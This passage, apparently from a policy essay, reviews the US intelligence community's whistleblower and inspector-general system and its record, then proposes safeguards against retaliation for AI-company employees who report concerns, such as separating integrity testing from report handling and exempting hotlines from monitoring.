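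An inspector general investigates waste, lawbreaking and abuse within an agency and can demand its records. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. This gives employees a legal way to reach people outside the agency who are already cleared to hear its secrets.

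Presidential Policy Directive 19, which Obama issued in October 2012, forbids agencies to retaliate against people who use these routes. It covers dismissals, demotions and decisions about security clearances. Covering clearances is important because an analyst can't work without one, and the courts generally refuse to judge whether someone deserves one. An employee who is unhappy with their agency's review can ask for another by a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. Congress has since written most of these protections into law.

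The record of this system is mixed at best. In 2014 the intelligence community's inspector general told Congress that CIA counterintelligence staff, while routinely monitoring government computers, had read emails about pending whistleblower complaints, including some between congressional staff and the office that handled such complaints. The same year, Senator Chuck Grassley said that the head of the FBI's insider threat program had told Grassley's staff that whistleblowers would have to register so that the program could avoid monitoring them. Such a register would make it very easy to identify everyone who had complained.

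Complaints of retaliation have rarely succeeded. In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 such complaints at six agencies. The agencies had upheld only one, after 742 days. Even if only a tenth of the complaints deserved to succeed, the agencies would have rejected 18 of the 19 good ones. Investigations are also slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that investigations by six inspectors general took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office.

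The outside panels have been willing to find against powerful people. In 2016, one concluded that the National Security Agency's inspector general had himself retaliated against a whistleblower. The agency proposed to dismiss the inspector general, who appealed. But the panels can only recommend a remedy, and employees generally can't take the matter to court.

The independence of inspectors general also depends on the president. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress got the complaint within weeks, and Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

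An AI company could copy the best parts of this system more easily than the agencies can repair it. It can treat the removal of access to model weights as possible retaliation, just as the directive treats the loss of a clearance. It can also agree in advance to follow an outside reviewer's decision. But it has no one like an inspector general, since its compliance staff report to the management they may have to investigate. The board would have to hire someone for the role, guarantee their budget for several years, and ensure that only the board can dismiss them.

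### Safeguards and their costs

The people who run integrity tests should not investigate reports. If one team does both, it can single someone out for a test because they filed a report, and even an honest team will find it hard to forget who has reported. The two teams should have different managers and keep their records separate.

An outside auditor who sees both the testing records and the reporting records can check whether people are selected for testing at random. Suppose a company tests a random 5 percent of its staff each quarter, and 20 people file reports over a year. On average, one of the 20 should be tested in the quarter after they report. Random selection would produce five or more only about 1 time in 400, so if that happens, the auditor should ask who made the selection.

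Keeping the testing and reporting teams separate costs money and can make a real thief harder to detect. The testing team might know that an engineer agreed to sell a document, while the reporting team knows only that he filed a complaint about a colleague. One lawyer should therefore be able to search both teams' records when there is specific evidence of theft, and should have to log each search and the reason for it. A small company may need to hire an outside firm to do one of the two teams' jobs.

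The company should exclude approved reporting routes from monitoring, so that the insider threat team can't see visits to the hotline's website, calls to it or messages to regulators. The CIA case shows that a general instruction to respect whistleblowers isn't enough when the software collects everything. An auditor can test the exclusion by visiting the hotline's website from an ordinary work laptop and then asking the insider threat team to find the visit.

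If a company exempts approved reporting routes from monitoring, a thief could try to send secrets through them, although the recipients are known and a real regulator is an unlikely buyer. Size limits help to protect the weights. If a form accepts attachments of up to 10 megabytes, somebody would need 100,000 submissions to send one terabyte. Limits don't protect a research secret that fits on one page, and a company has to accept that risk if it wants people to use the route. It can keep the exemption narrow by listing exact addresses and phone numbers, and it shouldn't exempt every encrypted message.

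The ban on tests that imitate a hotline, a regulator or a journalist should also cover tests that imitate lawyers, outside evaluators and nonprofits that support whistleblowers. If a company runs even one such test, the harm lasts long afterward because no announcement can prove that the company has stopped.

Spies do pose as journalists and activists, so a company that follows this rule will not know how its staff would respond to such an approach. Training can partly make up for this. The company can explain how these approaches work, publish the genuine contact details of every approved recipient, and show staff how to check an unexpected caller by contacting the organization the caller claims to represent.

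Before a company disciplines anyone who has filed a report within, say, the past year, someone outside management should review the case. The reviewer could be a director or an outside lawyer paid by the board. They would read the evidence, require written reasons, hear the employee's account and ask how the company treated others who broke the same rule. At OpenAI, such a review would have produced written reasons for the October firings and revealed the IT records on Wang's access before anyone lost their job.

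If a threat is urgent, the company should be able to suspend an employee's access to the weights within minutes, at full pay, before the review. The reviewer could then have ten working days to decide. A longer suspension would itself be a punishment, because researchers who can't use their models fall behind quickly.

Some employees will file a report to delay a dismissal they see coming. A delay of ten working days is acceptable if the reviewer confirms well-founded dismissals promptly. Anonymous reporters are harder to protect, because the reviewer doesn't know who they are. The simplest solution is to review every misconduct dismissal, whether or not the person has reported anything. If a company of 2,000 makes 40 such dismissals a year and each review takes ten hours, the reviews take 400 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Reviewing every case also avoids revealing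 to managers which of their staff have complained.

Retaliation can also come later, through a small bonus, a dull project or the denial of a new share grant. When the board compares reporters with similar colleagues after one and two years, it should therefore look at performance ratings and access as well as pay, promotions and departures. It should count voluntary departures, because managers can push people out by making their jobs unpleasant.

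Checking what happens to reporters requires a list of their names, which a hostile manager would want to see. An outside firm can hold the list and request pay and personnel data for the whole staff, so that the request doesn't reveal who reported. The firm should tell a named director about suspicious cases only if the reporter agrees. It must protect the data and delete the names when the two years of checks end. Some reporters will refuse to be on any list, and the company should let them, even though nobody can then check what happens to them.
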